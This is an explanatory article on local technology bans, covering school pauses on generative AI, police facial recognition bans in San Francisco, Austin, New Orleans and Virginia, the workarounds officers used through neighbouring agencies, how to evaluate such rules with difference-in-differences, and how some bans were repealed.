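# What Local Technology Bans Teach About Pausing AI in Schools, Agencies and Workplaces

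## What a local ban is and how to tell whether it worked

In a local technology ban, a city, school district, public agency or employer prohibits a technology in the places it controls, while the technology stays legal elsewhere. In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to forbid its own government to use facial recognition (MIT Technology Review, *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start*). Schools across the country restricted phones. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or answers on request. New York City paused it for nearly 600,000 students, according to Hidalgo's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026). Hours later, the Los Angeles district imposed a moratorium on AI on school devices for the 2026-27 school year (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026).

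Whether such rules "work" is more than one question. A rule can remove phones from every classroom without changing test scores. It can also do some good but last only a year because a legislature overrides it.

A ban is a rule with no end date that forbids buying or using a technology. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban meant to be temporary, so it has an end date or a promised review. Headlines use the two words interchangeably. New York City's rule on AI in schools is a moratorium: it runs for at least one school year, and officials promised to convene educators, parents, students and experts to assess it, as Chalkbeat reported in *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Some rules sound temporary but are in practice bans. Portland, Oregon, justifies part of its face recognition rule as protection until "better infrastructure and policies are in place", but the text sets no date and appoints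 nobody to decide when that condition is met.

An institution-level pause is a pause that an organisation, such as a school district, agency, hospital or employer, sets for its own staff, students, devices and purchases. School pauses mostly cover student-facing generative AI, which produces text, images or answers directly for a student. They tend not to cover tools that only teachers use, for instance to draft a lesson plan.

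### Limiting yourself and regulating other people

Portland's council did both on a single day in September 2020, which makes the difference easy to see. One ordinance barred city bureaus from acquiring or using face recognition, effective immediately. The city told its staff to check whether bureaus were already using the technology, and allowed a few exceptions, such as unlocking a work phone or hiding faces in a recording before releasing it.

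The companion ordinance barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, and it needed much more elaborate legal provisions. The council delayed its start until January 2021. The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* excludes the federal government, the State of Oregon and every other local government from its definition of "private entity", so they don't have to comply. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the damage or for $1,000 a day, whichever is greater, and a court may add lawyers' fees.

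A city that tells its own employees not to use a tool is acting much as any employer does when it decides what to buy, what staff may do at work and what runs on its laptops. A private hospital or law firm can make the same decisions without legislation. But a city needs lawmaking power to control what a shopkeeper runs on the shop's own cameras, and the shopkeeper can argue in court that the city lacks that power.

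American courts treat the two roles differently when a local rule conflicts with federal law. In *Airlines for America v. City and County of San Francisco* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restated the principle that when a government buys services or manages property as a private party would, courts presume that federal law does not override its choices. San Francisco owns its airport, and in 2020 it required the airlines there to give employees certain health insurance benefits. The city argued that it was only setting terms as a landlord. The court disagreed because the ordinance let the city impose civil penalties, including daily fines, and collect them through its own administrative proceedings, which a landlord cannot do. One judge dissented, viewing the arrangement as just a contract with a penalty clause that might not be enforceable.

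The dispute was over insurance, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to software. A city that declines to buy an AI product is acting as a customer, but if it fines other people for using that product, it is acting as a regulator and has to defend its actions as one.

### How states grant local power and withdraw it

That presumption concerns federal law. States can override local governments much more easily, because local governments exist under state law and the US Constitution does not mention them. A city's powers therefore depend on its state, and the National League of Cities, an association of local governments, describes two broad approaches that states take.

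Under Dillon's Rule, which dates to two 1868 decisions by an Iowa judge, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grant necessarily implies, and those indispensable to the local government's purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about a power, the locality lacks it. Home rule gives localities broader authority. From the early 1900s, many states wrote into their constitutions or statutes a standing grant of power over certain local affairs, so that cities could act on them without asking the legislature each time. The affairs covered vary by state, and courts keep reinterpreting the limits.

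The League divides local discretion into authority over the form of government, its functions, money and personnel. An order to city staff relies mainly on authority over personnel. A rule for every shop in town relies on authority over functions, which a state may have granted broadly or narrowly.

Preemption is the doctrine that lets a higher level of government limit or even eliminate a lower level's power to regulate an issue, according to a public health policy toolkit from ChangeLab Solutions (2021). How much home rule protects a local government from preemption depends on the state.

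Preemption statutes often address "political subdivisions", the legal term for units of local government that a state creates, such as cities, counties and, in many states, school districts. If a statute forbids political subdivisions from regulating companies that develop AI, a school district can probably still keep a chatbot off its own laptops. If the statute forbids them from restricting the use of AI at all, the district may not be able to do even that. Neither version limits a private employer's internal policy, because a private employer is not a political subdivision.

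### Four things a rule can forbid

Rules with nearly identical titles can forbid quite different acts:

1. Buying the tool. The district signs no contract for an AI tutor, though a teacher may still open a free one.
2. Using the tool, whoever paid for it.
3. Asking somebody else to use it. A detective who may not run a face search sends the photograph to a colleague in the next town.
4. Using information that the tool produced. The detective never asked for a search, but a name arrives from one anyway, and the question is whether anybody may act on it.

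The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition on city-issued software or devices, or information that comes from face recognition. A department that receives such information by accident does not violate the ban if it did not ask for the information and logs the event in its annual surveillance report. The code therefore restricts requests only indirectly, through the conditions on this exception. The language that a committee of the Berkeley City Council (2019) sent to the full council included "request" among the forbidden verbs, and likewise excused evidence about a specific crime that nobody had intentionally solicited.

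A school rule can have the same gap. Suppose a district forbids AI grading on its own computers, and a teacher sends essays to a publisher, which scores them with AI software and returns the scores in a spreadsheet. The district neither bought nor ran the AI, so whether the teacher broke the rule depends on whether it also covers asking others for AI grading and using the results, which many drafters don't consider.

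### Four questions for every case

1. Did people obey the rule? Purchase records, device logs and audits can answer this, and so can plain observation if the rule is a visible one. A bell-to-bell restriction, which is a school phone rule covering the whole day including breaks, is easier to check than a rule for lessons only. It is easier still with a lockable pouch, a sealed case that keeps a student's phone shut away until the end of the day.
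2. Which workarounds appeared? A workaround is a way of reaching the banned technology by a route that the rule leaves open or that nobody polices. Displacement is the broader result: use moves to another device, place or agency instead of stopping. Schools are especially exposed to it, because their filters work only on managed devices, the laptops and tablets that the institution itself owns and filters. A student's own phone is outside the fence.
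3. Did the rule last? Councils repeal rules, states preempt them and moratoria run out. A rule can also stay on the books after everyone has stopped enforcing it.
4. Did the outcome that its authors wanted to improve actually change?

The example of an invented district, Alder Valley, shows how widely the answers can differ. The district pauses student-facing generative AI for a year, hoping to improve students' writing. Chatbot visits from its laptops fall from 5,000 a week to 50. Teachers support the rule, and nobody tries to repeal it. But students write most of their essays at home, where they still use the same chatbots on family computers and their own phones. In the spring, the average writing score is 64 out of 100, up from 60 the year before, and the superintendent announces that the pause worked.

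On obedience the superintendent is right, at least for the laptops. The four points are another matter.

### Difference-in-differences, with round numbers

Test scores rise and fall for many reasons, such as an easier test, a new reading curriculum, or students recovering from a bad year. To separate a rule's effect from these other causes, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted the rule with the change in places that did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning a method for estimating cause and effect when the treatment was not assigned at random.

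Next to Alder Valley is Birch Hill, also invented, which never paused anything.

| District | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Valley (paused AI) | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Birch Hill (no pause) | 70 | 74 | +4 |

Looking at Alder Valley alone, the pause seems to have added 4 points. Looking only at the final scores, the district with the pause is 10 points behind, which makes the pause look harmful. Both readings are wrong. Alder Valley started 10 points behind, and scores went up 4 points where there was no pause. The calculation is:

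effect = (change in the place with the rule) − (change in the place without it) = 4 − 4 = 0

The best guess for Alder Valley's score without the pause is its own starting score plus the gain in neighbouring Birch Hill, 60 + 4 = 64. Its actual score was also 64, which gives an estimated effect of zero. If Birch Hill had risen only to 71, the same calculation would give an effect of 3 points.

The best-known use of the method has the same structure. Fougère and Jacquemet's *Difference-in-differences Method* describes how the economists David Card and Alan Krueger studied New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour by comparing fast-food restaurants there with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, where the minimum stayed at $4.25. They estimated a gain of 2.75 full-time jobs per restaurant, although many people had expected job losses.

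This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, the average score in both places would have changed by the same amount. The places need not be alike, and a 10-point gap at the start is fine if it would have stayed at 10 points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers check whether scores in the two places moved together in earlier years. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such tests often have low power, so they can easily miss a real divergence, and that passing one does not establish parallel trends.

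Two further conditions matter for school rules. The rule must have no effect before it starts. If Alder Valley's teachers gave up chatbots in the spring, while the board was still debating, the "before" score already contains part of the effect. The rule also must not affect the comparison group, as it would if Birch Hill's parents read about the pause and imposed one at home.

Comparisons can also mislead because schools and states adopt phone rules in different years. Suppose District C locks phones away in 2024, and the rule adds 2 points that year and 4 more in 2025 as teachers adjust. District D follows in 2025 and gains 2 points at once. The rule helped both districts, but an analyst who uses C as the comparison for D in 2025 will subtract C's 4-point gain from D's 2-point gain and conclude that the rule lowered D's result by 2 points. Roth and colleagues call comparisons between places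 that already have the treatment "forbidden", and they show that older regression methods include them without alerting the analyst. Newer methods compare adopters only with places that have not yet adopted.

Even a sound estimate describes only the average effect on the places that chose the rule. Districts that pause AI may well have unusually organised parents or unusually worried teachers, so the same pause might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

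### Why AI is harder to fence off

A council can keep out a camera system by refusing to sign the contract, and a phone can be put in a pouch. Generative AI, by contrast, increasingly comes as a feature of software that an institution already uses.

In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to school students of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) described schools wrestling with whether to permit it. School boards had no new purchase to approve or refuse. New York had to start disabling AI features in 38 products its schools already had under contract, and Chalkbeat found it unclear how officials would judge whether a product was free of them. San Diego's school board had earlier discovered unexpected AI in a contract. Alix Gallagher of Policy Analysis for California Education, a research centre at Stanford,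 said of such discoveries that it was "close to impossible for districts and schools to keep up".

An expert told Education Week (2026) that a district announcing a ban on generative AI is probably turning off chatbots and tools that write students' essays or solve maths problems. Such a ban leaves many other AI features running. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search results, though nobody can "unsee" an answer at the top of the page. By late November the district had disabled the summaries on school devices, ABC News reported in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

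Facial recognition rules ran into a small version of this problem, because ordinary phones and laptops can recognise their owner's face. The San Francisco code now lets a department keep such a device on four conditions: the manufacturer installed the feature on a product the city needs for other essential work, the city did not acquire the product for that feature, nobody can delete the feature, and the department does not use it. A school could copy the first three conditions for its laptops with little change. The fourth would be harder to meet, because face recognition on a phone stays idle until somebody sets it up, while an AI summary appears as soon as a student searches for anything.

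## San Francisco and Austin: police facial recognition bans and the searches done by neighbours

San Francisco's ban on police facial recognition grew out of a mistake by a licence plate reader. In 2009 an automated reader misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as a stolen car, and six police officers forced her onto her knees at gunpoint. According to Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, the city began to re-examine its surveillance policy after that stop, and the result was the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance. Much of the ordinance covers other technologies. Departments that wanted plate readers or drones had to get the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to approve a written policy for them, but they could not have facial recognition at all.

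The police officers' union emailed its supporters a form letter to send to supervisors, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*. The police department responded more mildly, saying that it did not use facial recognition and proposing amendments. POLICE Magazine reported that the bill's sponsor, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, accepted some of them. If the department's statement was accurate, the ban stopped very little existing use when it took effect.

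Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never before seen communities halt a surveillance technology, and that they usually argued about one and then adopted it with promises of oversight. The board approved the ordinance on 14 May 2019, and it took effect on 15 July.

San Francisco's ban applied to city departments, including the police, but not to shops, federal agents, state agencies or the police of neighbouring towns. It applied only loosely to the District Attorney and the Sheriff, who are county officers under California law. Because a city may not obstruct their investigations, they can exempt a technology by certifying in writing that compliance would interfere with their work. The District Attorney has 26 exempt technologies and the Sheriff has 22, including facial recognition software in both cases, according to the San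 Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025).

### How far the bans spread

Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans the same year as San Francisco. More cities followed in 2020, after Minneapolis police murdered George Floyd. Austin's council passed its ban that June, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Others included Boston, Pittsburgh and Madison, Wisconsin, and Minneapolis followed in February 2021. About three years after San Francisco's vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the texts of 17 local bans.

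The most recent count comes from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, cited by MacMillan (2024) in the *Washington Post*. The association counted 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition. Councils can reverse these votes, as New Orleans did, so the number of bans in force in late 2026 could well be different.

The City of Austin's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) makes it city policy not to use facial recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigation, law enforcement or surveillance. It is shorter than San Francisco's rule but wider in that it also keeps private companies from using the technology on city property, which the city can do as a landlord rather than as a regulator. The city manager can approve exceptions in cases of imminent danger.

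### How an officer gets a search without running one

The main workaround needs nothing more than email:

1. An officer has a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera. This is the probe image.
2. The officer sends it to someone whose agency has the software. That may be a neighbouring police department or a fusion center, an office where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence.
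3. Somebody there runs the image against a database. The software returns a list of similar faces, perhaps dozens, and a person picks the likeliest.
4. The name comes back to the officer.
5. The officer treats the name as a lead and looks for other evidence, such as a witness or a matching tattoo. Prosecutors then use that evidence in court and usually have no duty to tell the defendant about the search.

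The city has bought nothing and installed nothing, and its own computers show only an email with a photograph attached.

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the board in a letter that two of its officers had made the requests, usually to the fusion center.

| Date of request | Crime | Sent to | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2020 | Robbery | Fusion center | None |
| 28 May 2020 | Robbery | Fusion center | None |
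| 28 May 2020 | Assault on an elderly man | Fusion center | None |
| 17 June 2021 | Stabbing | Fusion center | None |
| 23 June 2021 | The same stabbing | Daly City police | None |

The letter's introduction gives a total of four requests about three incidents, but the letter goes on to describe five requests about four incidents. MacMillan's figure is "at least five".

The department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, 14 months after the law took effect, so the officer who sent the first three requests may not have known the rule. The other officer has less of an excuse, because in January 2021 the department had sent all its members a bulletin stating that they could not lawfully use facial recognition information from outside agencies either.

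The searches did not help. Police sent out three bulletins with the stabbing suspect's picture and found him when a San Francisco officer recognised him.

Bulletins also make the department's count less reliable. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a fusion center, ran the picture through its software and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for a search and that officers had already recognised the man. In The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, said the center runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. If that is right, officers can get a face search by asking for an identification, without requesting the search itself.

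Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that he had seen evidence that police commonly did this. The department's spokesman called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Neither offered a number. The 2023 letter does not settle the matter because it covers only requests. It omits the gun case, although the code requires departments to log unrequested results.

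### Thirteen results in Austin

The same route worked better in Austin. MacMillan obtained emails through public records requests and from anonymous sources. The emails showed that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 face searches since the 2020 ban, all from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north. Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of images scraped from social media and other websites.

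Austin officers explicitly asked Leander police for a search at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander supplied results and it is not clear that anyone in Austin had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches. An Austin detective wrote to him in December 2022 that "our Robbery Unit" had recommended him. So at least some people in that unit knew they could get searches through Leander and told a colleague, which is hard to explain as one or two officers misunderstanding the policy.

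Some searches appear to have found matches. "That's him! Thank you very much," one Austin officer replied, and prosecutors later charged the man in the pictures with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed robbery. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors cite a matching hand tattoo and clothing seen in a video on social media. A department spokeswoman said neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches and that the department would review them.

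Clearview's terms only slightly hindered these searches. The company forbids police customers from sharing access outside their agency, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the export of results. The Leander officer seems to have continued by pasting images into emails.

### What the ordinances say about other people's searches

San Francisco and Austin had both forbidden the use of information that came from facial recognition, but many other cities had not. In early 2021 The Markup examined 17 bans, and officials in six cities said that police could still get facial recognition results from someone else. EFF reviewed the texts of bans in 17 jurisdictions and found that 12 had no clause letting police use another agency's results when investigating a specific crime. It objected to such clauses where they existed.

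| City | What police may do with a search that somebody else ran |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Use it, because the ordinance leaves alone any technology that another government entity operates |
| Madison | Use it, even if it comes from a business, according to the police |
| Boston | Not ask for it, though police may have access to results through other agencies |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Use it as evidence if it comes from a law enforcement agency, but not from a business |
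| Northampton, Massachusetts | Disputed: the text has no exception, but the police chief says officers may use results from agencies and businesses |
| San Francisco | Not ask for it; a department that receives it unasked must log it |
| Austin | Not use it in investigations, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger |
| Berkeley | Not request or use it, whatever the source; the city must generally destroy and log anything that arrives by accident |

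Northampton's ban does not say whether police may accept facial recognition results from others. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that officers could not spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and so could not accept a result from anyone. The police chief concluded from the same law that they could. No case had forced anyone to resolve the disagreement.

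Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, voted for his city's facial recognition ban under protest. He pointed out that city police already had access to the technology through the state of Pennsylvania, and he called the bill "window dressing". The bill's wording supports his criticism, since an officer who emails a photograph to a state analyst probably does not break Pittsburgh's rule, though doing so would break San Francisco's.

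A ban's wording also affects what reporters can find. An outside search violates a strictly worded ban, so somebody may investigate, report or leak it, but the same search is lawful under a loosely worded ban and leaves no breach to uncover. MacMillan's findings therefore don't show that San Francisco and Austin obeyed less than Pittsburgh did.

Amendments can open loopholes in even a strict ban. San Francisco's ordinance, as first proposed, covered "any information obtained from Face Recognition Technology", according to the text quoted in 2019 by the Tenth Amendment Center, which supported it. The current San Francisco Administrative Code adds that the technology must be on "City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The addition fits a section that also deals with phones that unlock by face, but read literally, it could exclude a match that Daly City's software produced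 on Daly City's computer. The police department has not read it that way. Its 2021 bulletin covered information from "non-city entities", and its spokesman accepted that the outside requests broke the ordinance. A lawyer defending the city, however, might argue for the literal reading.

EFF advises drafters to ban information obtained with the tool as well as the tool itself, and to ban asking others to use it, as Berkeley did. It also wants officials to log every accidental receipt of such information, so that somebody can notice if accidents become frequent.

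### Who checks, and what happens to an officer who breaks the rule

San Francisco relies first on departments to report on themselves. They file surveillance reports, which must include any complaints against them and how they responded. The Controller's Office noted that if a department leaves out a complaint, neither the board nor the public has a way to learn of it. No city body was responsible for monitoring compliance. The committee that helps departments through the approval process had one full-time employee for the ordinance, while the privacy and AI team in neighbouring San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time.

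The Controller is the second check and must by law audit departments' use of surveillance technology. The 2025 audit checked whether 11 sampled departments had followed the approval procedure and whether 12 had filed their reports. It found that 31 technologies in use since before the ordinance still had no approved policy, and 22 of those belonged to the police. The audit is useful, but reviewing paperwork will not uncover an email asking Daly City to run a search.

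Residents can also enforce the rules. Anyone who alleges a violation must first write to the city, which then has 30 days to correct it. If it does not, they can sue, and the city pays their legal fees if they win. This procedure works for missing documents, which a department can produce late, but it works poorly for past face searches, because nobody can undo them and it is unclear what would count as correcting one.

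Residents' groups have used the clause at least twice. In 2020 EFF and the ACLU backed a suit over police use of a business district's cameras to watch protesters. The suit failed, including on appeal. In July 2024 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued over 42 missing policies and over the face searches that officers had passed to NCRIC and Daly City. Its director, Brian Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, said police had "ignored every single right-to-cure letter", according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. In mid-2026 he told 48 Hills that his group was still litigating over the ban (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*).

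The last check is punishment, and there seems to have been little. The police department told MacMillan that the city had imposed no consequences on it, and would not say whether it had disciplined the two officers. Its internal affairs division investigated the 2020 requests, and the Department of Police Accountability, a separate city agency, investigated those of 2021. Boudin said he had been wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on a banned search. That is a kind of sanction, but it depends on the prosecutor knowing about the search.

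Other cities have stronger remedies, and EFF recommends combining them. Minneapolis keeps evidence from a banned search out of court. Oakland lets anyone sue without showing that a camera caught their face, and gives damages to people the city subjected to a search. Brookline, Massachusetts, makes violations grounds for workplace discipline, and Berkeley protects employees who report them. Excluding the evidence looks like the most promising of these for the Austin problem, because a detective who asks Leander for a name to build a case has less reason to ask if a court could throw out the resulting evidence.

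### Why records requests found what the audits did not

Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. The Markup described a Jacksonville case in which police used it to identify a man who had sold $50 worth of cocaine but left the search out of their report. Defence lawyers cannot challenge a search they do not know about, so the courts, which expose many kinds of police misconduct, mostly miss this one.

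After the 2020 gun case, EFF asked San Francisco police for 11 categories of records about facial recognition and NCRIC. The department sent one document, a statement it had already given to reporters. When EFF complained to the city's public records appeals body, the department found 20 more pages, including the bulletin and the replies from other agencies. It still could not find any agreement with NCRIC, although its own chief chaired NCRIC's executive board. The appeals body ruled unanimously that the department had broken state and local records law, EFF reported, but it took a year and a half to get a hearing. In 2021, Secure Justice got documents confirming the outside searches, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The department's letter to the board followed about two years later.

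Records requests reveal only what someone wrote down, at agencies that someone thought to ask. They would miss a phone call to a friend in another department. MacMillan's 13 results all came from one suburb.

Licence plate readers are a useful comparison because every query to a plate database leaves a log entry. In May 2026 San Francisco police ran a routine audit of their own plate database and found 299 searches in roughly a year that NCRIC had made on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies. The department ended that access and announced it in a press release, according to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026). Here outsiders were using San Francisco's data, the reverse of the face searches, but in both cases one agency asked another to do what it could not do itself. The department found the plate searches without a lawsuit or a records request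 because it held the log, whereas the neighbouring agency holds the log of face searches.

### Oversight since 2025

San Francisco has been loosening its checks on surveillance. In 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which eased parts of the ordinance for the police, and that December the board cut departments' surveillance reports from every year to every two years. In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to stop residents who win a suit under the ordinance from recovering their legal fees. He argued that the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and that Hofer stood to profit from a law he had helped to write, The Voice of San Francisco reported. EFF replied that fee awards are routine in civil rights and environmental law because few residents can pay a lawyer to enforce a public rule. Dorsey is right that it looks bad for an author to sue under his own ordinance,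 but the city pays these fees only when it loses, so a baseless suit would earn the lawyers none, though the city would still have to pay for its defense. The bill was still pending in July 2026, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

That month the board voted 7–4 for a 362-page clean-up of the city's codes. One of its changes cut the surveillance audit from once a year to once every five years, Mission Local (2026) reported. Lee Hepner, who helped write the 2019 ordinance as Peskin's aide, told the Public Press that over five years departments could erase the relevant data and the time limit for suing could run out.

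Austin's council, by contrast, adopted the TRUST Act on 23 April 2026. The act requires a privacy assessment and public review before a department can contract for surveillance technology, and it bans tools that use facial recognition, according to City Cast Austin. It mainly covers what the city buys, and Austin police never bought Clearview, so its effect on requests to Leander is less clear. A Texas AI law may also override part of it.

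### Was the ban a sham, or did it cut use to a handful?

Hofer, who gave MacMillan the department's letter, said that San Francisco police had repeatedly violated the ban and were not taking it seriously. The same letter can also be used to argue that the ban restrained them. The department, which investigates serious crimes every day, admitted to five requests in three and a half years, made by two officers, with no matches. Without the ban, it could have bought a system and run searches routinely.

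"Sham" is too strong a word for San Francisco's ban. It kept the software out of the department, so each search required an officer to find a willing outsider and wait for an answer. The department also conceded that the requests were violations, which it probably would not have done if nobody expected the rule to apply. But "a handful" is based on the department's own count of explicit requests, which leaves out bulletins. If Boudin is right about the bulletins, the real number could be many times higher.

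Austin's ban is harder to defend. Its police received the results of at least 13 searches, some of which produced suspects, and detectives recommended the Leander officer to one another. Still, 13 results since 2020 would be few for a large police department with its own licence. The ban probably reduced use there without stopping it.

The comparison figures are missing. Nobody has published how many searches San Francisco officers requested from NCRIC before July 2019. The department said it did not use facial recognition, but its officers may already have been asking others to run searches for them. There is also no figure for a similar city without a ban over the same years, when the software was improving and becoming more common.

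NCRIC's search log, sorted by requesting agency, could supply both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that San Francisco's requests fell from 20 a year to 5, while those of a nearby city with no ban rose from 20 to 60:

effect = (5 − 20) − (60 − 20) = −55

The ban would have prevented 55 searches a year, far more than the drop of 15 suggests, because use would otherwise have grown. Suppose officers switched to bulletins after the ban, and these led to 40 extra searches a year. San Francisco's figure after the ban becomes 45, and the estimated effect shrinks to (45 − 20) − 40 = −15. Whether the ban mostly prevented searches or mostly rerouted them would depend almost entirely on those bulletins. The log would therefore have to include searches that NCRIC ran on its own initiative.

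Daly City, for example, would be a poor comparison city, because any searches it ran for San Francisco would raise its own total and make the ban look more effective than it was.

Counting searches would not show whether the ban prevented any false arrests, which was one of its main purposes. MacMillan counted seven innocent Americans whom police had arrested after a facial recognition match, six of them Black. The count comes from lawsuits and is surely too low, but even several times as many cases nationwide would be too few to show whether a ban made a difference in one city.

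A city that wanted better evidence could require officers to log every photograph of a suspect they send outside the department, with the case number, the recipient and any name that comes back. Dallas, which allows facial recognition, has a similar system for its own searches. A detective has to submit a request, one analyst runs the search if the request is approved, and a second analyst reviews the results. The police could tell the Dallas Observer that they had turned down four requests.

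## New Orleans and Virginia: facial recognition bans that were repealed

Lawmakers in New Orleans and Virginia changed their bans, whereas the bans in San Francisco and Austin stayed in force while officers found ways around them. New Orleans allowed its police to request face searches again 19 months after forbidding them, and Virginia's ban on local police use lasted one year.

### New Orleans, 2020: banning a tool the police had denied using

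New Orleans police said for years that they did not use facial recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that they did, through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. When the ACLU of Louisiana asked for records that month, the city first replied that the department "does not employ facial recognition software". Emails the city released in December showed detectives following a standard procedure for asking the state to run searches. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told the council he had not known that his department had access, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020).

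The New Orleans City Council passed its ban by 6 votes to 1 on 17 December 2020. City officials could no longer obtain, access or use facial recognition, or information derived from it. The ordinance also banned predictive policing software, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, and devices that imitate mobile phone towers. Police could still use facial recognition evidence that reached them without the city's request or knowledge.

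Councilman Jason Williams wrote an earlier draft with the local group Eye on Surveillance. It would have required approval procedures and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system, but the council dropped those requirements.

Ferguson wanted the council to wait while he wrote a policy. Williams and Councilwoman Helena Moreno answered that the city should ban the technology until it had a comprehensive policy, or until the software became more reliable and less biased. They won the vote, but they had also told opponents what would have to change for the ban to end.

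### The 2022 vote

Homicide reports in New Orleans rose 67% over two years compared with the two years before (Dave, 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*). In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, far more per head than any other U.S. city (Myers, *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*). Ferguson, Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several business and civic groups argued that a depleted police force needed every tool it could get.

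The ban probably did not cause the rise in homicides. Homicides jumped across the United States in 2020, in cities with and without bans, and New Orleans's ban took effect only at the end of that year.

In February 2022 Councilman Eugene Green proposed bringing back all four banned tools. He withdrew that proposal in June, then proposed a narrower one that kept the bans on predictive policing and on tracking people by their traits. It passed 4–2 on 21 July, and Cantrell signed it a week later, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing on Use of* (2022). Police still could not run face searches themselves, but they could ask the state's fusion center to run one for crimes listed in the ordinance, which numbered 39 by Insurance Journal's count (2022).

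The council's membership had also changed. Five of its seven members had joined since the ban, and Williams had left to become district attorney. Of the four who voted to loosen the rule, only Joe Giarrusso had sat on the earlier council. He must have switched sides, because a different member had cast the only vote against the ban.

The police brought no evidence that face searches solved crimes. Councilwoman Lesli Harris asked Sergeant David Barnes how often officers had used them before the ban and with what results, and he had no figures. "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works," she said. She and JP Morrell voted against the repeal. Moreno was at home with Covid symptoms, and without her vote the council failed to pass amendments that would have required a judge's review before each search and regular reports on whether the searches helped.

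### Virginia: a ban with a door built into it

Virginia's 2021 law barred every local police department and campus force from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a state statute expressly authorised it. The State Police were exempt and kept using their own image system, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022).

The law had no end date, but many of the legislators who voted to replace it saw it as temporary, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SB 741 Support Letter* (2022), which urged the governor to sign the replacement, called the original law a "moratorium".

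Scott Surovell, a Democrat, sponsored the replacement, Senate Bill 741. It first passed the Senate 26–14 on 15 February 2022, with Democrats supporting it 17 to 4 and Republicans opposing it 10 to 9, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022). Some opponents thought it too loose, including Senator Ryan McDougle, a Republican, who said it was "not as restrictive as it should be". The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) lists 54 delegates and 27 senators in favor on the final vote. The bill became law on 27 April and took effect on 1 July.

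Elections since the ban passed had brought in a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, and a Republican House, but Democrats supplied 16 of the 27 Senate votes for the repeal. By Surovell's account, the bigger change was in the drafting, where facial recognition companies had little input in 2021 but had lobbyists who came prepared in 2022. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the effort for the ban and was by then out of office, told Dave that the companies wanted a model law to defeat bans elsewhere.

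The new law came with conditions:

- The software must find the right person at least 98% of the time in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, with minimal variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.
- Police may not follow an identified person through public places in real time, or build a face database from live video.
- An officer may not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest or search warrant.
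- An operator who runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour, with a heavier class of offence the second time, according to LegiScan's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022).

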